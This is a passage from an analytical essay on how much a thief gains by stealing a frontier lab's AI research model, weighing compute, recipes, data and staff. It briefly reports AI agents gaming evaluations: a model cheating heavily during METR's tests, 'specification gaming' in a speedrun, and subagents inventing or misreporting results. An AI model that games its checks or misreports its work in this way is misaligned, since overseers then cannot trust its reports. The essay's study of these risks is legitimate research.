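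In six months of OpenAI's data, researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This is the most useful figure for judging what a thief would lose by not having the lab's researchers. Some of the interventions may have been unnecessary, and OpenAI doesn't say how many of the tasks would have succeeded without them. It used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which probably removed many of the open-ended ones.

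Agents also now give researchers some of the help they used to get from colleagues. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours for people with broken experiments reported falling attendance, and one stopped holding them. A thief could benefit from a model this good at finding faults. However, OpenAI's agents fix OpenAI's infrastructure, and the company doesn't separate what they learned in training from what they look up in its code. The same model might troubleshoot more slowly on another company's systems.

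Anthropic gives each new model the same task, which is to take code that trains a small AI model and make that code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 52-fold in April 2026, according to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*, a summary of a report Anthropic published in June. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

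The 52-fold figure measures only how much faster an agent made one training program. The possible speedup depends on how slow the original code was, and labs have already spent years speeding up their real training code. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* also points out that Anthropic's test trains its model on ordinary processors instead of the specialised chips that labs use for large models. The task does show that an agent can far outdo a person at speeding up a program when it can time every attempt.

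Anthropic has also tested judgement. It took records of research sessions in which a researcher made a wrong turn, showed a model the session up to that point and asked it what to do next. Mythos Preview chose a better step than the researcher 64% of the time, up from 51% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Because the test covered only moments where the researcher had made a mistake, a model could do well on it and still make worse choices than the researcher over a whole project.

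In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings. In August, the company had reported that its automated alignment researchers, agents that work on making AI systems behave as intended, mitigated ten target failures. Such agents start from a problem someone has already identified, and finding the problem is often much of the work.

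Outsiders have seldom been able to check the labs' evidence. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI agents, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI research and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed people who use its model, but METR thought the answers were weak evidence of the overall level of risk because the sample was small, the questions were poorly suited to the purpose in their framing, and well-calibrated answers are hard to get. METR also objected that Anthropic hadn't considered how much AI might speed up research before automating it completely. That objection also applies to theft, since a model that still needs supervision could be very valuable to a thief who has people to supervise it.

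### Why agents do better with a score

When a program can score each attempt, an agent can change something, run the program, keep the change if the score improves and repeat. A bad idea wastes only the computing time needed to test it, so the agent can make up for mediocre judgement by trying more ideas. Developers can also train models directly for this kind of work, using the program's scores as rewards in reinforcement learning.

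Speedruns are the clearest public example. In these contests, people or agents try to train a small model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Prime Intellect ran 18 models on a version of the nanoGPT language-model speedrun, in 153 unaided runs of up to eight days. Kirgis and colleagues list the speedrun among the tasks on which agents have reportedly beaten a human baseline. In a July post, METR (2026) cautions that such results are hard to generalise from, because people mostly report successes and it is often unclear how much human effort the same gain would take.

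Many of the gains come from tuning. The forum post *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* compares models on a contest to train an image classifier. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 got most of their improvement by shortening the training from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. Fable introduced new ideas, so newer models can do more than adjust settings. It also exploited gaps in the rules, the "specification gaming" in the title.

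Having a score doesn't guarantee success, since InnovationEval supplied one too. Part of the difference may be how much computation a reliable measurement takes. Each score in the CIFAR post is the average of 200 runs, which cuts the random error to about a fourteenth of a single run's (the square root of 200 is roughly 14). That is practical when training takes seconds or minutes. Researchers who work on large models can rarely repeat a run more than a few times, so they need to choose their experiments well and avoid reading too much into one result, and the agents in both independent tests were bad at this.

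Agents may also cheat to raise their scores. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated. Sol's horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable, though it concluded that Sol doesn't enable fully automated AI research. Agents don't always cheat, however. When Kirgis and colleagues searched their agents' logs for misrepresented results, they found that the agents had honestly reported findings that made their papers less impressive.

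Reproducing published work falls between tuning and open research, and agents have improved at it quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model must reproduce a paper's results from the original code and data. Success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the test's ceiling fifteen months later. A thief who steals a lab's code and experiment files along with its model could give the model this sort of work straight away, and would know what the right answers should look like.

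### A thief with researchers and a thief without

A rival developer with a strong research staff would get roughly what OpenAI's researchers get from their model, once the stolen model's agents had adapted to unfamiliar systems. Its people could choose the questions, notice when an agent had given up too early and rerun suspicious results. But the rival probably has capable agents already, so the theft would help only as far as the stolen model is better than the best one the rival could build, buy or download. That advantage could still be large if the lab keeps its best research model to itself or limits how much its public models help with AI research.

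A criminal group or government agency with few AI researchers gains more ability from the model because it starts with less. It could use the model for work whose success a program can measure, such as making the stolen model run faster on its own hardware or fine-tuning it for a particular task. These jobs mostly help it use the model it already has. To build a better one, it would have to choose among research directions with help from a model that chooses badly and sometimes disguises its failures.

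The model could do some of the checking itself. In the NeurIPS experiment, subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught each case. A thief could also have a program retest every claimed improvement several times, which would expose the kind of inflation Epoch found. But retesting doesn't show whether the research question was worth asking, and a thief without experienced researchers would have nobody to judge that.

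How much the lab's staff matter depends on how much of their work agents can do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The company called this an example of Amdahl's law, which states that when one part of a process gets faster, the remaining parts limit the total speed. The law gives a simple way to compare someone who steals the model with the lab.

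Take a project that the lab's people would finish in one unit of time. Agents can do part of it ten times faster, and people still have to do a share *h*. The thief's staff need four times as long as the lab's staff for any given work, but the stolen agents work just as fast for the thief as for the lab. The times are then:

lab's time = (1 − *h*)/10 + *h*

thief's time = (1 − *h*)/10 + 4*h*

| Share left to people | Lab's time | Thief's time | Thief's time divided by lab's |
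|---|---|---|---|
| All of it (no agents) | 1.00 | 4.00 | 4.0 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 0.88 | 3.1 |
| 5% | 0.145 | 0.295 | 2.0 |
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.0 |

The numbers are invented and apply to a thief with as many chips as it needs. When people still do a fifth of the work, the thief finishes in less than a quarter of the time it needed before the theft, but still takes three times as long as the lab. Most of the relative gap closes only as agents take over that last fifth, so the portable-copy view gets stronger as they do. The independent tests suggest that the final tasks that need people include choosing questions and judging results. Aschenbrenner's scenario is at the bottom of the table, where the thief's lack of good researchers no longer matters.

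### The same model in two labs

None of these tests measures how well a lab's internal research model would do research outside the lab, which is what a thief would most want to know. OpenAI and Anthropic studied their agents in-house, with the company's code, scaffold and staff, so success might come from the model or from its surroundings. Epoch and Kirgis et al. studied general models outside the companies that made them. Failure there might mean that agents can't do research yet, or only that these agents had never trained on a research lab's own work.

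An experiment could separate these explanations by moving a model from one lab to another. It would compare two models of similar general ability, only one of them trained on the first lab's internal work. Both would attempt current research tasks in the first lab and then in a second lab that the trained model had never seen. They would have the same number of chips and the same basic scaffold in both labs, and the first lab would withhold its memory files and repositories when its model moved. Researchers who didn't know which model had produced which result would grade the work, preferably after checking whether any improvements held up in larger models.

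The important quantity is how much of the advantage from internal training survives the move:

portable share = (trained model's score − ordinary model's score in the second lab) ÷ (the same difference in the first lab)

If the trained model led by 20 points in the first lab and by 15 in the second, it would have kept three quarters of its advantage. A share near zero would suggest that the training had mostly taught the model the first lab's libraries and conventions, while a share near one would support the view that the model is a portable copy of the lab's research capacity, at least for the skills tested. Running the whole experiment both with and without researchers supervising would also show how much a thief could expect to gain with or without researchers of its own.

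A company is unlikely to lend its best research model to a competitor, but it could test the model's portability by giving it to an internal team cut off from colleagues, internal code and past results. If the team were existing staff, the model would probably look more portable than it is, because they would still know how the company works and what it had already tried. The team would have to be new recruits or people from a business the company had just bought.

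An outside group could start by testing MiniMax's M2.7, since its weights are public. If MiniMax ran the same tasks with its internal scaffold and notes, comparing the results would show how much the scaffold and notes contribute. The comparison would show less about the effect of training on confidential work, because MiniMax hasn't disclosed how much of its own research it used to train M2.7.

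## How much can a thief with little computing power do with the model?

The experiment just described gives both labs the same number of chips. A real thief would often have fewer chips than the lab it robbed, and a research model needs chips both to run its agents and to run the experiments they design. With fewer chips, the thief can run fewer agents and has less computing power for each agent's experiments. How much this slows the research depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments, and economists who tried to measure that got contradictory results. Supporters of the portable-copy view can reply that the lab's recipes already contain the results of its experiments, so a thief who has the recipes need not repeat those experiments.

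### Chips for agents and chips for experiments

Research agents are already expensive to run. OpenAI researchers at the 90th percentile of agent use consume more than $7,000 worth of tokens a day at public prices, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. At $7,000 a day, one such researcher would use $1.75 million worth over 250 working days, and a hundred would use $175 million worth. That is more than the $141 million MiniMax spent on all its research and development compute in the year to September 2025, a figure that *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) takes from the company's stock-market filings.

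A thief with its own chips would not pay public prices. Epoch AI considers a 50% margin on running models plausible in its breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending. At that margin, running the model at cost would halve the bill, but the thief might run it less efficiently. Banerjee doubts that a country such as Russia could match OpenAI's prices, because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale.

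Outsiders don't know how labs divide their chips between agents and experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) found almost no figures on what labs spend on running research agents. It does quote OpenAI's statement in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, so it could still be fairly small.

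AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will eventually use 5–10% of its compute to run its AI researchers and 35% for their experiments. At those rates, a lab with 100,000 chips would use about 7,500 to run AI researchers and 35,000 for experiments. A thief with 10,000 chips could run as many AI researchers as the lab, but that would leave only 2,500 chips for experiments, a fourteenth of what the lab uses, and none for training new models or generating data.

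Agents should need less compute to run over time. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites an estimate that better software cuts the compute needed for a given score on a graduate-level science test by a factor of about 3.2 each year. Some of that saving comes from new, smaller models that match older ones, so a thief who kept running the same stolen model would not get all of it. The lab's agents would come to need less compute too.

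### How well labour can replace compute

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe research with a standard formula from economics, the constant-elasticity production function:

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is effective research effort, K is compute for experiments, and L is labour, which includes people and the agents a lab can run. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ × L^(1 − γ).

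If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a lab that wants to keep its costs down will use about σ% more compute per researcher. If σ is zero, every experiment needs a fixed amount of labour, so extra researchers have nothing to do. If σ is below 1, a shortage of compute limits output, however many researchers there are. If σ is above 1, enough labour could in principle make up for any shortage of compute.

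Suppose a thief has as much AI labour as the lab but only a tenth of its experiment compute. With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1. If the lab's K, L and F are each 1 and the two inputs have equal weight, the thief's output is 1 ÷ (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.18, or about 18% of the lab's.

| Elasticity | Thief has the lab's AI labour and a tenth of its compute | The same, with two thirds of the weight on compute | Agents must also run on that tenth |
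|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Equal weights may overstate what the thief can do. If a lab spends its money efficiently, the weight on compute should equal compute's share of research spending. Tadepalli cites an estimate that this share is about two thirds, and the third column uses that weight.

In the last column, the thief has a tenth of the lab's labour as well as a tenth of its compute, because the number of agents also depends on chips. The formula has constant returns to scale, so a tenth of both inputs produces a tenth of the output, whatever the elasticity. Dividing the chips differently would not help if the lab already divides its own optimally. The thief's human researchers could raise its output somewhat. Tadepalli models research differently, with AI doing some tasks and people doing the rest, and finds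 a similar limit. Total research cannot exceed what the staff can do plus what the agents can do on the available chips. A more capable AI model can do more kinds of task, but the same chips then have to cover all of them.

The thief can reach the higher figures in the second column only if its agents take few chips to run or it can get chips for them elsewhere. If the elasticity is 0.5, even unlimited labour would raise the thief's output only from 0.18 to 0.20. If it is 2, ten times the lab's labour would give the thief about three times the lab's output on a tenth of the experiment compute. The elasticity therefore matters a great deal if the thief can run very large numbers of agents, but makes no difference if it can run only a tenth as many as the lab.

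A thief with a tenth of the lab's research effort may progress at more than a tenth of its speed. In Whitfill and Wu's full model, the speed at which algorithms improve is proportional to F^λ, where F is research effort and λ is at most 1. A λ below 1 means that researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If λ were 0.5, for example, the thief would progress at about a third of the lab's speed, assuming both started with equally good algorithms.

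### Estimates of the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from the choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in those years. If compute can easily replace labour, the companies should have responded by using much more compute per employee. They fitted the equation

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

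where H is the number of employees, w is the average wage and r is the price of compute. From 27 yearly observations, they estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. With equal weights, this would give a thief who had the lab's labour and a tenth of its compute about 0.46 of the lab's output.

They then tried a second version, because larger models need larger tests. An experiment that was nearly full-scale in 2018 would be tiny today. This version replaces K with the number of near-frontier experiments that a company can afford:

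E = x × (research compute ÷ training compute)

The factor x allows for learning from smaller tests. If results from experiments at a thousandth of full scale reliably hold at full scale, x is 1,000. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, the thief would produce a tenth of the lab's output no matter how many agents it had.

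The data are too weak to decide between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. In the second version, this implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong. The estimated elasticity would be affected if the true ratio changed over time, but not if it stayed constant at some value other than a third.

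Their first estimate also depends on the data and method used. It falls to 1.49 using only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 using a different way of pricing compute. Whitfill and Wu call the 0.89 result qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 means that a shortage of compute limits output. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive. Economic models of AI-driven growth usually assume values between 0.5 and 0.67 for substitution between tasks, but Tadepalli notes that these values come from studies of labour and capital in whole economies.

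In the second version, progress depends on research compute relative to the size of the models being developed. A thief with a tenth of the lab's research compute can run only a tenth as many near-frontier experiments if it wants to train models as large as the lab's. If it settles for models trained with a tenth of the compute, it can run as many experiments as the lab. It might then improve its small models as fast as the lab improves its large ones, though they would remain small.

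The thief would also benefit if the stolen model predicted large-scale results from small experiments better than people do, because that would raise x. In the independent tests, however, agents tended to draw strong conclusions from small, weak experiments.

On some tasks, a shortage of chips to run agents may matter little. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR study of agents working on the nanoGPT speedrun. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. A thief could afford that much, and spending more on the same task would add little. But the result is weak evidence about research that needs large experiments.

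### Whether the model could improve its way out of the shortage

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops in AI research are "not currently strong enough" to produce self-sustaining acceleration, though they appear to be getting stronger. Acceleration would be self-sustaining if agents found better algorithms, those algorithms produced better agents, and each round of improvement made the next one come sooner. A thief with few chips could then keep accelerating its research without adding chips or people.

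Cunningham and colleagues' calculation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method behind the index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitting a single ability score for each of 179 models to their results on 38 benchmarks. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that multiplying training compute by about 2.7 adds roughly 6.5 points to a model's score, and they assume that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. They also assume that doubling research effort doubles efficiency, since both have roughly tripled every year. Under these assumptions, the loop can sustain itself only if each extra point raises research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

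One estimate of how close current models come starts from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. In early 2025, 16 points of progress earlier, studies had not clearly shown any benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (1.09^16 is roughly 4). The engineers probably overestimated the gain, which would make the true figure even lower, but an average over the whole period could hide a higher recent figure.

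Tadepalli is less sure that the loops fall short. His simulations drew uncertain inputs from published estimates, and 49% of the draws produced an explosion of progress on fixed compute. He warns against reading the 49% as a probability. His model also leaves out experiment compute, the input a thief with few chips would most lack.

In Whitfill and Wu's model, if the elasticity is below 1, better AI labour alone can't keep research accelerating unless new ideas become easier to find as algorithms improve, which they consider fairly implausible. If it is above 1, an explosion is possible.

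In these models, whether research accelerates depends on how strongly improvements feed back into it, and not directly on the number of chips. If the feedback became strong enough, research could therefore also accelerate for a thief with a tenth of the lab's chips. The thief would start from a lower level of research, and the lab would be accelerating in the same way with ten times the compute.

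### Recipes as experiments already paid for

Stolen training recipes are a stronger argument for the portable-copy view than self-improvement is. A lab may test dozens of alternatives on expensive chips before it chooses a training method. A thief who reads the recipe learns which one the lab chose, without needing the computing power to repeat the tests.

Epoch AI's figures suggest that knowing what works could save a thief a great deal of compute. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute, but only about $500 million went on the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Denain and Wu conclude that a competitor who learns what works could reproduce the results for a fraction of the original cost. On these numbers, a thief with a tenth of OpenAI's research compute would have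 just enough for the final runs.

The breakdown is approximate. Epoch AI relied on press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors, which included projections for the last quarter. It also estimated the cost of each training run. For GPT-4.5, the largest model, it assumed between 40,000 and 100,000 chips, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low values together give about $130 million, and the high values nearly $1.2 billion. The breakdown also measures spending, and experiments usually keep chips less busy than final runs do, so experiments may account for a smaller share of the actual calculations than of the spending.

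A tenfold saving is also close to the most a recipe could provide. OpenAI spent some of the other $4.5 billion on synthetic data, which a thief would have to steal or generate again, and some on developing models it had not yet released.

If recipes save experiments, companies that follow the leaders should spend more of their research compute on final runs, because they can learn from the leaders' results. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern at two Chinese developers:

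| Company | Research and development compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax fits the prediction, but Z.ai hardly does. MiniMax's share depends on an uncertain estimate for its video model, Hailuo, and drops to about 12% if Hailuo is excluded. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. Both companies used more than three quarters of their research compute on something other than final runs, even though they could learn from published work and from the behaviour of leading models. A stolen recipe would be more detailed than those sources. But unless these companies spent their money badly, followers evidently still need many experiments of their own.

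A thief who has the lab's best model has little reason to train it again. The thief needs the recipe for the next model, which the lab's experiments may have only partly settled. Records of failed experiments could narrow the search for the rest, but the model may reproduce them poorly.

### What a year of recipes is worth

Another way to value a recipe is by how much training compute it saves. Researchers measure gains in algorithmic efficiency by how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) is the usual source for a rate of about threefold a year. It covers 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and estimates that the compute needed for pre-training halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to a range of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold a year.

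More recent estimates tend to be higher. Ho and colleagues, who used the combined benchmark scale, put the rate at about sixfold, with a wide range. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says it could be tenfold or more, but that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten. It adds that most of the gain might come from better data, in which case the name "algorithmic progress" would be misleading.

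The highest estimates are for catch-up progress, the rate at which the computing power needed to match an existing model's capability falls. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a 16-fold to 60-fold fall per year, based on models from 2023 to 2025. Unlike the threefold estimate, this includes post-training. A commenter in the paper's forum discussion thought a 16- to 26-fold yearly fall in the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was reasonable, or slightly high, but that it overstated catch-up algorithmic progress.

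Catch-up rates include the progress followers make without theft, by reading papers, hiring people and training on other models' outputs. If catch-up is that fast, a rival would soon get much of the value of a stolen recipe without stealing it.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training recipes. If efficiency triples each year, a rival with recipes one year behind the lab's and a tenth of its training compute has 1/3 × 1/10, or about 0.033, of the lab's effective compute. The theft gives the rival the lab's recipes, which raises its share to 0.10.

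One can also express this as a delay, the time since the lab had the same effective compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth in training compute by a factor of four to five each year. The table uses a factor of 4.5 for both sides.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Rival's effective compute before the theft (lab = 1) | After the theft | Months behind before | Months behind after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
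| 3-fold | 0.033 | 0.10 | 16 | 11 |
| 6-fold | 0.017 | 0.10 | 15 | 8 |
| 16-fold | 0.006 | 0.10 | 14 | 6 |
| 60-fold | 0.002 | 0.10 | 14 | 5 |

The delays apply to models that the rival trains itself. The stolen weights give it the lab's current model immediately, and it might be unable to train a better one for several months. A year's worth of recipes moves the rival's own training forward by about five months at the lowest rate of progress and about nine at the highest. In every case, the rival still has a tenth of the lab's effective compute.

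A year is also a long lead among leading developers. Ho and colleagues found that the ten most capable models they studied, including models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 points of each other on a scale where the frontier moved 0.55 points a year, a gap of roughly four months. If recipes improve threefold a year, a four-month lead is worth about 1.4 times as much compute, so a close competitor would gain much less from a theft than the table suggests.

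### Recipes that need large models

These sums hold only if a recipe multiplies the value of every chip equally, whether its owner has a thousand chips or a million, and that may not be true. Tadepalli describes a study in which Gundlach and colleagues retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. The researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. This was the product of a factor of 2,700 from changes whose benefit grows with scale and a factor of only about 2.6 that was independent of scale.

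Cunningham and colleagues show what this could mean with a deliberately extreme formula. Capability (C) is usually modeled as algorithmic efficiency (A) times training compute (T), or C = A × T. They use C = min(A, T) × T instead, so better algorithms help only when there is enough compute to use them.

Suppose the lab has A = 1 and T = 1, and the rival has A = 1/3 and T = 1/10. The rival's capability is 1/10 × 1/10 = 0.01. Stealing the lab's recipes raises its A to 1, but the smaller of A and T is still 1/10, so its capability remains 0.01. Its old recipes were already better than its chips could use. Reality probably lies between the two formulas. Cunningham and colleagues report one estimate that efficiency has improved about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest.

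Instead of relying on the lab's recipes for large models, a thief with little compute could have the model look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as some academic groups do. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs may have found so many methods that work best at large scale because they were building ever larger models and had little reason to look for others. The thief could also test the new methods at full size, since its final models would be small. But this would be new research, and the lab's recipes would save the thief fewer experiments.

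### After the theft

The theft closes the gap in recipes on the day it happens. From then on, each side depends on its own research. Suppose the lab's algorithms become three times as efficient every year, and the rival improves its own at 0.32 of that pace, the middle figure from the production-function example. The rival's efficiency then grows by a factor of 3^0.32, or about 1.4, a year. Its algorithms are about half as efficient as the lab's after one year and less than a quarter as efficient after two. At a tenth of the lab's pace, the rival's algorithms would be about 37% as efficient as the lab's after one year. Publications, staff who change jobs and a smaller loss from duplicated work would slow the rival's relative decline.

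Stealing the model does not close the existing compute gap between the rival and the lab. To stay at even a tenth of the lab's compute, the rival has to keep adding chips at the same growth rate as the lab. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute of all kinds in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

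A rival could make the gain last longer by using it to pay for chips. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' models, better AI brings in revenue that pays for more compute. A company could build stolen recipes into its own products without anyone outside noticing, and earn more from them for a while. Selling access to the stolen model itself would be riskier. Banerjee thinks the original developer could easily recognise it, for instance by having trained it to respond to a secret phrase.

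A thief who keeps access to the lab's network could also steal each new recipe as the lab writes it down, and so avoid falling behind on algorithms.

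## What do data, training systems and organisation add that a model file lacks?

A thief who stole each new recipe as the lab wrote it down, and who had plenty of chips, would still have to gather data, keep a large cluster running and decide which of many possible changes to make to the next model. Meta described this work in unusual detail for Llama 3, a family of models it released in 2024. The numbers are old, but the account is still a good guide to what a lab has besides its models.

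### Data that a lab has to keep making

During Llama 3's pre-training, Meta raised the share of non-English and mathematical text, added more recent web pages and cut back on sources that turned out to be poor (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*). A thief can't work out these decisions from the finished weights, and even a written list of them would be of limited use without the text they refer to.

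After pre-training, Meta refined the model with human feedback. Two versions of the model answered the same prompt, and an annotator chose the better answer, rated how much better it was on a four-level scale and sometimes edited it. Meta used these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers. It then had the main model answer each prompt 10 to 30 times and trained it on the highest-scoring answer. Meta ran this cycle six times and gave annotators harder prompts as the model improved.

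People's comparisons of a model's answers become less useful as the model changes. When Meta trained its model directly on these comparisons, it used only the newest batches because they matched the answers the model was currently giving. Someone who stole every comparison would still need new ones for the next model.

A stolen model could help produce fine-tuning data. Models generated most of Llama 3's fine-tuning data in 2024, and Meta used earlier versions of Llama to filter and rewrite examples. Judging the quality of the data is harder. When Meta used both its reward model and a prompted Llama to select good examples, their selections often differed. Meta kept every example that either one selected, because this found the most good examples on an internal test set. A thief would need a similar test set.

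Reinforcement learning also needs environments, which are graded tasks and the sealed-off computers where a model attempts them. A stolen model keeps the skills it learned in its environments, but a thief who takes only the model can't use them to train a successor. Stolen agents could write new environments, but people would have to check the grading programs because agents exploit gaps in the rules, as Fable did in the CIFAR speedrun.

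Other companies also hold some of a lab's data. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described an April breach at Mercor, a major supplier of training data to leading American AI companies. Hackers took four terabytes of data, and Toner thinks much of it could probably be used to train advanced models. Some kinds of data may therefore be easier to steal from a supplier than from the lab.

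Developers who give their weights away still keep their data. A September report by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, counted 16 notable open-weight releases (models that anyone can download). None came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative requires for a model to count as open source, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. This might mean that developers value their data more than a finished model, although fear of copyright claims would also give them a reason to withhold it.

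### Keeping a large run going

In ordinary large-scale training, all the chips work on each step together and exchange results before starting the next. If one chip fails, the rest stop and the job restarts from the last saved copy of the model. Over 54 days of training the largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 chips, Meta recorded 466 interruptions, of which 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours. The run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training because software handled nearly all the restarts. Engineers had to intervene significantly only three times.

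Small clusters also have hardware trouble. *LLM360 K2* (2025), an account of a 65-billion-parameter open model, reports problems almost every week on 480 chips. The team kept four spare machines ready.

At 100,000 chips, failures are too frequent to restart the whole training run each time. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, put the failure rate at Meta at one every 18 minutes, and a restart takes up to 10 minutes. They divide the cluster into groups of thousands of chips, each with its own copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group stops. That group fetches the current weights from healthy chips while the others continue. It contributes nothing to that step's update but finishes the step with the same weights as the other groups.

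| Training job | Chips | Failures | Time spent on useful training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Up to 16,000 | About one every 3 hours | Over 90% |
| Later Meta job | About 32,000 | 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day | 95–97% |
| Meta, ordinary restarts | About 100,000 | One every 18 minutes | 44% |
| Meta, new method | About 100,000 | One every 18 minutes | 80% |

The new method gets about 1.8 times as much training out of the same chips, but lacking it probably wouldn't hinder a thief much. Someone with a few thousand chips doesn't need it, since ordinary restarts worked well at 32,000 chips. Anyone with 100,000 chips is probably a large developer whose engineers can read how the method works in Meta's paper.

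Knowledge of a particular cluster is harder to transfer. In the 32,000-chip job, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by corrupted numbers to only seven machines, and finding the causes took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped to enormous values, and engineers had to work out which machine held them. A research model trained on records of such searches might do the next one faster, but it would still have to find out which of the thief's machines were faulty.

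### Small tests and the choice of changes

No lab can try every idea at full size, so it needs small experiments that predict the results of large ones. For Llama 3, Meta trained models of up to 16 billion parameters on budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² operations and found the best amount of training text for each budget. It then fitted a curve:

N\*(C) = A × C^α

The curve relates the computing budget, C, to the best number of training tokens, N\*. Meta extended it to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, 3,800 times the budget of its largest test. At that budget, the predicted best choice was a model with 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens of text, and Meta built one with 405 billion parameters.

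A research model could memorise the constants in this formula, but small gaps in a recipe can matter. Grattafiori and colleagues give A as 0.29 and α as 0.53, and those values produce only about 10.5 trillion tokens. An exponent just under 0.538 gives the right answer, so they presumably cut it to two decimal places for print. The error might not hurt a thief much, because Meta found that a large model performs about equally well over a range of sizes near the best one. A bigger difficulty is that the constants describe Meta's data, so a thief with different text would have to repeat the small experiments.

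Meta also had rules to keep its test results trustworthy. A separate team prepared the pre-training text and had strong incentives to keep test questions out of it. Only a small group of researchers who didn't work on the model could run or see the human evaluations. Grattafiori and colleagues call such organisational decisions "pivotal" and note that technical papers rarely discuss them. A thief could learn these rules from a paragraph, but it would be harder to get a team to follow them when everyone wants a better score.

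A careful lab may deliberately keep its best tests secret and out of its research model's training data, because it can't use a test to measure a model that has trained on the answers. A thief who took only the weights wouldn't get those tests.

Someone also has to decide which changes go into the final run. Two changes that each help in a small trial may cancel each other out, or make a large run unstable. Meta tried more complicated architectures and training methods for Llama 3 and decided the benefits weren't worth the added complexity. More than 200 people worked on the models for at least two thirds of the project. Their discussions produced a fairly short recipe that a model could learn, but the next model needs new decisions.

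### DeepSeek, xAI and Meta

Three companies give some idea of how far one asset can make up for another, although none of them is a clean experiment.

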